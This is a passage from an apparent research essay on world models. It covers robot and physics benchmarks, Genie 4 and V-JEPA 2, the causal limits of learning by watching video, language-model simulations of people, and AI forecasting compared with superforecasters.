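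This test is weaker evidence about world models than the other two. A robot can play a toy piano by repeating movements that have worked before, and the balance controller handles some of the hardest physics. Failure doesn't show that a world model is missing either, because a model might correctly predict what a plate will do and still be unable to position the fingers. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate test with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing up bottles from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, with no change to the model.

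*Robots' Last Exam*, a benchmark from late November, helps to separate the two problems. According to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, nine models attempted 16 complete jobs in simulation, such as preparing a drink. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five with free-floating grippers, but no model finished any with a realistic robot body. The body clearly accounts for some of the difficulty, but Claude Fable 5.2's 11 failures with grippers suggest that the models also lose track of long physical tasks.

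### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Some researchers think that better scores on such tests will never amount to scientific discovery. Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues this in *LLMs can't jump*, using Einstein's general relativity as the example.

Zahavy divides reasoning into deduction, which draws conclusions from premises; induction, which generalizes from many cases; and abduction, which proposes an explanation for something surprising. He grants that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that they can also manage simple abduction, such as choosing the most likely of several known diseases. But Zahavy thinks they can't invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

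Einstein had very little data to go on when he developed general relativity. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a lift that accelerates through empty space. Everything the physicist drops hits the floor as if it had fallen, so Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy argues that this step depended on simulating a physical experience, and that language models can't do this because they work only with symbols. He suggests that interactive simulators like Google's Genie could supply this ability.

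The argument about errors confuses training with use. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, but a trained model can notice a contradiction between two theories without a new error to learn from. Zahavy himself thinks a modern AI could spot the conflict between Newton's physics and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light. Later evidence also weakens the claim about physical experience. The agents in *DiscoverPhysics* and *Unsatz* had no bodies and received only data, yet they worked out many laws that no textbook contains. Astra built its own simulators when it needed them.

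These results don't refute Zahavy's central example, because every world in those benchmarks provides data that contradict a wrong theory, and Einstein had hardly any such data. Zahavy would also predict the agents' trouble with hidden structure and their tendency to keep whatever fits best. But none of this supports his claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. A direct test would be to train a language model only on texts from before 1907 and see whether it ever proposes that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

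His remedy is also doubtful. A good simulator of Newton's physics would show objects dropping together in the accelerating lift, but Einstein already knew that they would. His contribution was to see that this made gravity and acceleration the same phenomenon, and a simulator wouldn't supply that idea.

### How general, coherent and accessible the knowledge is

The knowledge inside the best agents is already very general, since one model can handle strange physics, puzzle games and parts of a warehouse job. It isn't yet universal, even in the working sense. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on a benchmark of 42 robot tasks. It did so by excelling at tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. Specialized robot models were better at precise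 movements. (A later section covers how well language models forecast world events.)

Coherence is harder to judge. In one test by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, and Astra's results in unfamiliar games would be hard to explain if its models of those games were that inconsistent. Still, what an agent learns in one world carries over only partly to the next. In *Unsatz*, agents that had a correct program for one world solved a related world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one.

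The biggest obstacle to using this knowledge apart from the agent is getting access to it. Researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe. Li's team could get those answers from the rules of Othello, and Beckmann and colleagues could get them from a map of Manhattan. Nobody could label the activations that represent an unknown disease mechanism, so probes are better for checking a world model than for learning something new from it.

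The programs that agents write are much easier to use. A law that an agent submits in *DiscoverPhysics* runs without the agent, has no goals, and gives predictions to anyone who supplies a starting position. It passes all four tests of separateness, which counts against the claim that broad knowledge must stay inside agents. But each program covers only one small world, and the agent had to experiment in that world before writing the program.

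## Stand-alone models of the physical world, and whether watching is enough

Each program that an agent writes in *DiscoverPhysics* describes one small world. Several companies are instead each training a single simulator on video of as much of the physical world as they can get. These simulators are the closest thing so far to a stand-alone model of the physical world. They learn mostly by watching, and researchers disagree about whether watching can teach a system what an action would do.

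### Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Genie 4 turns a written description or an image of a place into video that responds to the keyboard. While the world runs, the user can type a sentence to change the weather, move the camera or add a character. Genie 4 also generates sound, including characters' spoken replies.

Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Genie 3's worlds dissolved into chaotic images after about a minute, TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reported. Genie 2 could run for 20 seconds at most.

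Genie 4 depends on Google's Gemini models. Gemini Omni keeps the look and behaviour of the simulated world realistic. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as a kind of director that monitors the scene, splits a task into steps, checks whether each step has happened, and changes the plan if the user interferes. In a robotics experiment, the larger Gemini 4 Argon wrote out the steps of a task and passed them to Genie 4 as text captions. SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports that the two models simulated a humanoid robot playing draughts this way.

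The director makes Genie 4 better at showing a planned event but could make it worse at predicting what would happen. If Gemini keeps adjusting the plan until the robot has moved its piece, the video shows what success would look like, but an engineer wants to know whether the robot would drop the piece. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that Google said the previous version "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. A simulator like that can pass the goals test of separateness. Genie 4 might also pass with the director switched off, but not while another model is steering events toward a goal.

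Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists several faults:

- Objects and visual details drift over time, especially in long runs, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around.
- Interactions between several independent agents are often inaccurate.
- The model can't reproduce real places exactly.
- Written text is often legible only if the user's description included it.
- A session lasts a few minutes.
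- The sound isn't always accurate.

For a universal model, the difficulty of representing real places accurately may be the most serious of these limitations. To predict what will happen in your street if the council removes a crossing, a model has to start from your street as it is now, whereas Genie 4 starts from a plausible street.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has adapted Genie 3 to simulate driving. Waymo (2026) says that most simulators in its industry learn only from a company's own road data, whereas Genie 3 had already learned from a huge, varied set of videos. Further training taught it to produce lidar readings (distances measured by laser) along with camera images.

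Engineers can control the simulation by driving the car, by changing the road layout or the other road users, or by typing a description. They can put the car in front of things the fleet would almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant. They can also replay a recorded drive with a different choice, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

Waymo's announcement gives no figures for the accuracy of these simulations. They may not need to be very accurate to expose weaknesses in a driving system, because a test is useful if the elephant behaves as an elephant might. But estimating how often the car would crash requires correct probabilities. The replayed drives are especially hard to check, because whether going ahead would have been safe depends on whether the other driver would have braked, and the recording can't show that. Waymo could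 compare the simulated drivers' average reactions with real ones in similar encounters, but it couldn't verify the result of any single replay.

### Predicting pixels and predicting features

Genie 4 and the Waymo World Model produce images. LeCun thinks that a world model shouldn't have to. The best-documented system built on his alternative is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 and which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe in detail. (LeCun is one of the authors. AMI Labs builds on the same approach, and another author, Michael Rabbat, now leads its work on world models, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.)

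The two approaches differ in which error the training tries to reduce:

pixel prediction: error = distance between the predicted frame and the real next frame

abstract prediction: error = distance between the predicted features and the features of the real next frame

Features are the numbers that an encoder network computes from an image. In a video of a ball rolling under a tree on a windy day, a model that predicts pixels is penalized for every misplaced leaf, even though the leaves' positions are unpredictable. An encoder can leave the leaves out of its features, so a model that predicts those features can learn the ball's motion without being penalized for the leaves.

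Using features saves work because they can leave out whatever can't be predicted. They aren't shorter than the image, since V-JEPA 2 turns each image of 196,608 pixel values into 360,448 numbers when it controls a robot.

V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting the features of hidden patches of a video from the visible ones. To stop it from giving everything the same features, the researchers computed the target features with a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's.

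Nobody can check an abstract prediction by watching it. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor also can't recover anything the encoder has dropped. The lost information hardly matters for a robot that moves cups, but it would matter for a universal model.

### The argument that watching is enough

LeCun and others expect a system to learn most of what it needs from observation. Their case rests on four premises:

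1. Recordings show nearly every kind of physical event that people care about.
2. A network can't predict such recordings well without learning how objects behave.
3. That knowledge is mostly the same whoever is acting, so a little footage with a record of the actions is enough to connect it to a robot's or a player's controls.
4. The connection also holds in places that the labelled footage doesn't show.

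If all four are true, a company could build a universal model of the physical world from an archive of video and a small set of action records. It wouldn't need a general agent to collect the data, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect the agent first.

V-JEPA 2 and a system from Google DeepMind called Dreamer 4 provide the best evidence that a little action data goes a long way:

| | Video without actions | Video with actions | Hours without per hour with |
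|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1,000,000 hours | Under 62 hours | Over 16,000 |
| Dreamer 4, 100-hour test | 2,441 hours | 100 hours | 24 |
| Dreamer 4, 10-hour test | 2,531 hours | 10 hours | 253 |

#### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

After training on internet video, V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing parts of a scene, but its predictions didn't take an agent's actions into account. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on clips of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The new predictor learned to predict the features that would follow each movement of the gripper.

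To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It then plans one movement at a time, choosing the one whose predicted features come closest to those of the picture. The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data, with 20 trials per task. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy that had trained on over a million recorded robot runs and on the same collection of remote-controlled clips:

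| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

They also planned with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that predicts images. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidate movements, so some of its failures may be due to slowness rather than bad predictions.

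These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but the tasks were short and people helped the system. For pick-and-place, they supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, because the system often couldn't infer from the image which direction a movement would go. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the planning results of such systems as "promising yet still limited".

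More recent work suggests that 62 hours wasn't enough. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's encoder but trains the predictor on a large mixture of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Premise 3 seems right that most hours of training data don't need to include actions. It's less clear that the amount that does is small, since a robot that does household work would have to learn about thousands of kinds of contact.

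#### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, measured how many action records are enough. Their model, Dreamer 4, trained on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. The researchers withheld the keyboard and mouse records for most of the footage, then compared the model's predictions with real footage it hadn't seen. They used two standard measures of how closely one image matches another, PSNR and SSIM. In the results below, 0% is the score of a model that trained without any action records, and 100% is the score of one that had them all:

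| Action records | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only from the game's ordinary landscape, tested in its two other realms | 76% | 80% |

The last row supports premise 4. Those two realms have different scenery, blocks and monsters, and the model's only training data from them was unlabelled video. The model still predicted fairly well what a player's actions would do there. The video was necessary, because a model trained without it made poor predictions. But the controls work the same way everywhere in Minecraft, so this transfer was easier than one from a human hand to a robot's gripper.

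Hafner and colleagues then trained an agent entirely inside the model to find diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The agent found one in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games. It was the first to do so without practising in the real game, though for this experiment the model had the action records for all 2,541 hours. People also tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall, by playing inside the model. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change.

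Dreamer 4 also shows one way to keep an agent's goals out of its world model. The policy and the world model share one network, but connections run only from the world model to the policy, so the task can affect the predictions only through the agent's actions. When the researchers added the policy, they also stopped training the predictions on clips selected for success, because those clips would have made the predictions too optimistic.

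### Two explanations of the same footage

The main objection to learning by watching comes from causal inference. Observation alone can't in general reveal what an action would do, because different causes can produce identical recordings.

Suppose a camera films a machine in a workshop for 1,000 hours. A fan stands beside the machine. The fan is on for 500 of those hours, and the machine jams in 400 of them. In the 500 hours with the fan off, it jams in 100. Two explanations fit:

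- *Dust.* A thermostat turns on the fan when the workshop is hot. The fan blows dust into the machine, and the dust causes jams. Heat alone does no harm.
- *Heat.* The thermostat turns on the fan when the workshop is hot. Heat causes the jams, and the fan makes no difference.

Both explanations predict exactly the same footage, but they disagree about what would happen if a worker took control of the fan:

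| Chance of a jam in an hour | If dust is the cause | If heat is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed hours with the fan on | 80% | 80% |
| Filmed hours with the fan off | 20% | 20% |
| After a worker disconnects the fan | 20% | 50% |
| After a worker leaves the fan on for good | 80% | 50% |

The 50% is the average over hot and cool hours, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the footage gives P(jam | fan off), but the worker needs P(jam | do(fan off)), where "do" means someone sets the fan from outside. If heat is the cause, the first probability is 20% and the second is 50%.

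A million more hours of film wouldn't help, even with a thermometer in view, because the film would never show a hot hour with the fan off. But a worker could settle the question quickly by unplugging the fan in ten of the hours when it would have been on. The worker should see about two jams if dust is the cause, and about eight if it's heat.

A video model could predict this footage perfectly and still give the worker bad advice, because the limitation can be in the data rather than the network. This doesn't refute premise 2, since the network may well learn how machines usually behave.

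### Other people's experiments

An obvious reply is that recordings are full of other people's actions, and can also contain unplanned experiments. Suppose the thermostat sticks, so that the fan stays off in 25 of the 500 hot hours. If the film shows the thermometer, a viewer can count the jams in those 25 hours and should find about 5 if dust is the cause, or 20 if it's heat.

Internet video has many cases like this, such as people dropping plates and mechanics replacing one part at a time. Text adds the results of randomised trials. The reply is strong for everyday mechanics because when a hand pushes a cup, the cause is visible, the effect is immediate, and a hidden factor seldom moves both the hand and the cup. DreamZero's improvement from 12 minutes of video of people doing new tasks fits this.

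The reply is weaker when people have reasons for their actions that the camera doesn't show. If a mechanic unplugs the fan whenever the machine makes an odd noise, and the noise also precedes jams, a silent film would make unplugging the fan look like a cause of jams. Medical records have the same problem on a large scale, because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients.

Recordings also lack the actions that sensible people avoid, which is probably why the taxi networks learned so little from efficient routes. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a relevant theorem and experiment by LeCun, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero on LeJEPA, a more recent system that predicts features. They proved that LeJEPA recovers the true hidden variables of a scene, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a bell-shaped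 distribution and the data cover the possibilities roughly evenly.

They then trained it on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints and measured how well the joint angles could be recovered from its features, using R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for guessing the average every time. R² was about 0.95 when the footage showed the arm in evenly spread positions, but never exceeded 0.5 when it showed the arm pursuing a goal.

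That result weakens premise 1, because most recordings show people pursuing goals. It is also a problem for the component view, because an agent doing its job collects the same narrow kind of data as a skilled person. The agent has an advantage only if it sometimes acts in order to learn, as the worker did with the fan.

The causal objection is therefore right that someone has to act, but it doesn't follow that the learner has to. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model was trained on the recorded actions of an agent that drove at random. A company could pay people to run experiments, or send out thousands of simple robots to push things around, and train a separate model on the logs. This would be less efficient. A learner that can choose its next experiment may need ten hours to learn something that a passive one can learn only if its logs happen to include the right event, such as an accident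 with a thermostat. In fields such as drug discovery, where each experiment is expensive, that difference could decide which kind of system learns first.

### Whether the physics is right

TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* objects that a model can convincingly show a ball rolling down a hill without having learned any physics. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens.

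Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight video generators the first frame of 40 simple experiments, along with a description of what should happen next. The tasks include pendulums, reflected light, melting ice and magnets. The researchers then measured the resulting videos. In one task, a ball flies off at 45 degrees and lands at the height it started from. Its greatest height H and the distance R it travels are

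H = v² / 4g and R = v² / g

where v is the launch speed and g is the strength of gravity. H/R should therefore be 1/4, whatever the speed or the scale of the picture. Another task checks whether two pendulums of the same length but different weights swing in time.

The best model scored 57.76 out of 100. Fifteen of the 100 points are for keeping objects steady and recognizable, so a smooth video with entirely wrong physics could still earn them. If the best model's videos were mostly steady, its average score for physics alone would be in the low fifties out of 100. The test didn't include Genie 4.

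Human judges also find frequent errors. In *Physion-Eval*, Du, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to look for errors in videos from five leading models, using scenes where the physics matters. The experts found at least one visible error in 83.3% of the videos from an outside viewpoint and in 93.5% of the first-person videos, which are the kind a robot would need.

Scores like these depend a lot on how researchers build the test. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited an older benchmark that compares generated videos with real ones and corrected 57.6% of its samples, which changed the ranking of six models considerably. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the failures in the other two studies are too common to be an artefact of scoring.

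In *PhySimCode* (2026), language models showed a different weakness. They were better at stating laws of physics than at recognizing them in a video. The models had to watch a short clip of a physical event and write a program that simulates it. The best model averaged 2.47 out of 5 for identifying the law the clip demonstrated, and only 7.7% of the physical quantities in the programs were within 20% of the true values. The models also reproduced the clips' appearance far better than their motion.

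### Whether the predictions help a robot

Most tests of world models are open-loop, which means they score the model's prediction without using it for anything else. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, found that every test in its world-model category works this way. Tests of what would have happened after a different action were the rarest kind for robots and other embodied agents, although a world model should help most with those predictions.

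In a closed-loop test, a robot or planner acts on the prediction, observes the result and gets a new prediction. This is much harder because small errors build up as the agent keeps acting on predictions, as *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose a simulator has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake in each second. A ten-second simulation would have an 82% chance of avoiding serious mistakes, but a two-minute one would have only a 9% chance.

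Video models that produce better pictures don't reliably make better predictions. In *WorldArena* (2026), two commercial video generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, scored highest for visual quality but gained little on the measures that matter to robots. Models built for robots followed an object's true path more closely. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), two of these models were more than three times as accurate on that measure as the commercial generators.

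The sequel also used world models to train and guide real robots. Several of the models almost never succeeded at pouring water or wiping a table, and success in a simulator poorly predicted success on the real robot. Another benchmark, World-in-World, tested planners in simulated tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports the benchmark's finding that visual quality doesn't guarantee success, and that it matters more whether the model responds correctly to the agent's actions.

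In a video of a robot pouring water, most of the pixels show the table, the wall and the robot's arm. A model can predict nearly all the pixels correctly and still put the water in the wrong place. A universal model would need training that gives weight to the small part of the picture that the outcome depends on.

### What weather models do better

Weather forecasting shows how good a model can become by watching alone. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours from now, and repeats this to forecast ten days ahead. The full forecast takes under a minute and was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that conventional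 forecast, has also run its own learned model since February 2025.

Weather is unusually suitable for passive learning. Thousands of instruments measure the same quantities every day, and the same equations apply everywhere. Most important, hardly anyone can change tomorrow's weather, so users rarely need to know how an action would affect it. GraphCast's data also depend heavily on older science, because meteorologists use a physics-based model to fill the gaps between measurements.

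None of the video models comes close to this in its own field. Genie 4 can show a storm on request, but it doesn't take in today's pressure readings or give the chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow. GraphCast models only the weather, not everyday objects such as umbrellas. It also wouldn't reliably predict what would happen if people changed the climate in a way not covered by its 39 years of training data.

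### How far these models are from universal

Today's broad simulators are far from universal in the working sense, even within the physical world. Weather models predict the weather better than they do, and models built for robots predict where objects will go better than general video generators do. Waymo had to retrain Genie 3 before using it for driving.

Their time horizon is also short. Two minutes is long enough for a robot to pick up a cup, but not for a cake to bake or a bridge to rust. And video leaves out much of the physical world, including temperature, force, chemical composition and the inside of the body, so footage of a patient taking a pill doesn't record what the pill does.

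Some of these gaps are closing quickly. Generated worlds stay consistent about six times longer after two generations of Genie, and more varied action data should help with contact and grasping. Neither improvement would supply the missing fields. The obvious source for those is text and measurements, which language models can already use. Google DeepMind says that "hybrid world models" are a promising path and that bringing Genie and Gemini closer together is an early step. These hybrids combine the reasoning of code and language models with pixel-level simulation.

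If that is the approach that works, the first broad model of the physical world will contain a general language model. It could still count as a separate system if it had a mode for predicting what would actually happen. But so far, Gemini's role in Genie 4 is to make the requested events happen rather than to make such predictions.

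## Stand-alone models of people and societies

Predicting physical events often means predicting people. For example, whether the mail-room robot meets a cart depends on when the cleaners do their rounds. *Agentic World Modeling* treats the social world as one of four domains a world model may have to handle, alongside the physical, digital and scientific worlds. A universal model would have to predict how a particular voter will answer a question, how many families will be evicted next year, and whether a bank will fail. Language models can already attempt all three, and researchers have compared many of their predictions with what people did.

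### Turning a language model into a simulator of people

A language model learns from text by millions of people, so it can imitate many of them. Researchers use three methods to make it simulate the people they want:

- *Prompting.* They give the model a description of a person and ask it to answer as that person would. The description can be a few facts, such as age and political party, or the transcript of a long interview.
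- *Fine-tuning.* They train the model further on records of what people chose.
- *Interaction.* They run many prompted copies, give each a memory, and let them respond to one another. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists simulations of a job fair, of diplomacy, and of universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

Simulated societies are the hardest of these to check, because nobody can run a real society twice, with and without a basic income. The best tests are of simulated individuals.

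Centaur is the best-known model made by fine-tuning. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. When tested on people who weren't in the training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for the specialist models psychologists had built for particular experiments.

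Centaur therefore did what a universal model has to do, but only within psychology experiments, where this single model outperformed specialist models in nearly all of their own fields. It also passes the four tests of separateness because it has a predictive objective, publicly downloadable weights, a usable interface and no goals.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether such success means that Centaur works the way a mind does. This matters to a forecaster only when the situation changes, because a model that relies on the wrong cues will then fail. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested for this in 2025 by replacing the instructions of some experiments with an instruction to always choose J. People would have chosen J, but Centaur still tended to predict the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of choices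 that had little to do with the instructions.

### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They put each transcript into a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The model picked the person's own answer 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so Park and colleagues described the simulations as 85% as accurate as the people were at matching themselves.

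A model can reach a figure like that with little information about any individual. If 90% of people say they would return a lost wallet, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone will be right 90% of the time without identifying anyone who says no.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test of this problem. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. A score of 1 means that every twin's answer matched its person's exactly:

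| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would give higher or lower answers, and 0.20 is weak. The twins weren't much better at predicting averages. Their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the real average, which is about as accurate as an estimate from asking eight to ten real people.

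In 2026, Park and colleagues repeated their study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. When given both an interview and survey answers, the model matched people's answers 72.8% of the time, while the people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. It also did better on Peng and colleagues' main complaint. When the model had only demographic facts, its answers agreed more often with a simulation of nobody in particular (75%) than with the actual person (61%). When it had the interview and survey answers, it agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the simulation (64%).

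Other distortions shrank but remained:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real ones | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Average error in predicting choices in money games | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (same people, two weeks later) |

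In the money games, people decided how much real money to share with or entrust to others. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have had an error of 0.28, so two hours of a person's life story did not improve the predictions. The simulated players put too much weight on maximizing their earnings. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that its twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks, than like real people.

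These simulations are therefore best at predicting opinions and worst at predicting decisions with something at stake, which are usually what governments and companies want to predict. They also exaggerate effects, which is a serious problem. In the five experiments Park and colleagues used, the model predicted well which effects would be larger, but a finance minister who took its estimates literally could expect a tax credit to work five times as well as it would.

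### AI forecasters against expert forecasters

Participants in forecasting tournaments predict events such as elections, wars and changes in oil prices, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. They often use the *Brier score*, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

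ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in such tournaments. In October 2025, the best language model in its sample scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

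Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the AI systems are competing with an extrapolation from them. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the weakness. A second problem is that the questions taken from prediction markets come with the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the price they were shown.

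Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a test that avoids the first problem. Ten of its best human forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots, and the bots can't see their answers. The score compares the median forecast of the humans with that of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot.

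AI systems also came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human teams at predicting events a few months away. Nobody has properly tested the AI forecasters over several years.

Some subjects remain hard to forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly in fields without close precedents. A universal model would have to handle those fields too.

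### Whether the leading forecasters are agents

The leading AI forecasting systems all search for information, and most choose what to look for. They would support the stand-alone view strongly if they only took a question and returned a probability. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two of the leading systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI averaged eight forecasts from Grok, its general-purpose model, which could search the web and run code. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and combines the forecasts of several models. If the result is far from the market price, another model reconsiders it.

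*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, gives examples of the research involved. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another.

Forecasting systems depend heavily on search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse in a live test. That system, described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), scores about 0.10 on live questions with search, so without it the score would be around 0.36, worse than answering 50% to every question. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past news day by day, GPT-5.5 became increasingly confident when it received no new articles. It was also badly overconfident when it searched only once per question, but repeated searches worked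 much better.

*ForecastGym* (2026) separates finding evidence from interpreting it. It saves the results that four search services returned at the time for each of 150 questions, then gives every model the same results. Switching the search service could change a model's score by more than the gap between the best and worst models. All the models were less accurate than the market.

This evidence only partly supports the component view. Training can't cover what happened this morning, so any useful model of society needs a supply of news, but the model doesn't necessarily have to collect the news itself. Metaculus runs simple bots that receive a news summary and a fixed prompt, and in spring 2026 the best of them finished in the top 20 of 173, according to Metaculus, though none made the top ten. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the extra machinery around a model adds about as much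 as nine months of progress in the models themselves. A bare predictor with a good news feed might therefore match today's leading agents within a year, though the agents would probably have improved by then too.

The forecasting agents are also agents in a narrow sense. Their searches change the information they have but hardly affect the events they predict, and their only goal is to answer the question they were given. Anyone who pays can query one, so the whole system could pass most of the tests of separateness, but the model inside it is usually the same general-purpose model that writes software and books flights. The best current knowledge of world affairs comes from general models working as agents, even though people can use it as if it came from a separate predictor.

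### How predictable a life is

Most of what happens to people leaves less of a public record than events that make the news. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) measured how well researchers could predict ordinary lives. They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, for families whose outcomes they hadn't seen.

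The best R² (1 would be perfect prediction) was about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Sophisticated machine-learning methods barely beat a simple regression with four variables. The teams also made their biggest mistakes on the same families, which suggests that the choice of method mattered little.

Their errors have two sources:

average squared error = average of Var(outcome | data) + average of (prediction − true average given the data)²

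The first term is how much outcomes vary among families that look identical in the data, and no model can reduce it without more data about each family. The second is the error from not having learned the right average for such families. A better model can reduce that error, especially since the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from. A language model may need fewer examples because it already has general knowledge about how lives go.

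More data would reduce the first term but not eliminate it. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. One reason is that some causes, such as a death in the family or an unusually good teacher, come after the last survey.

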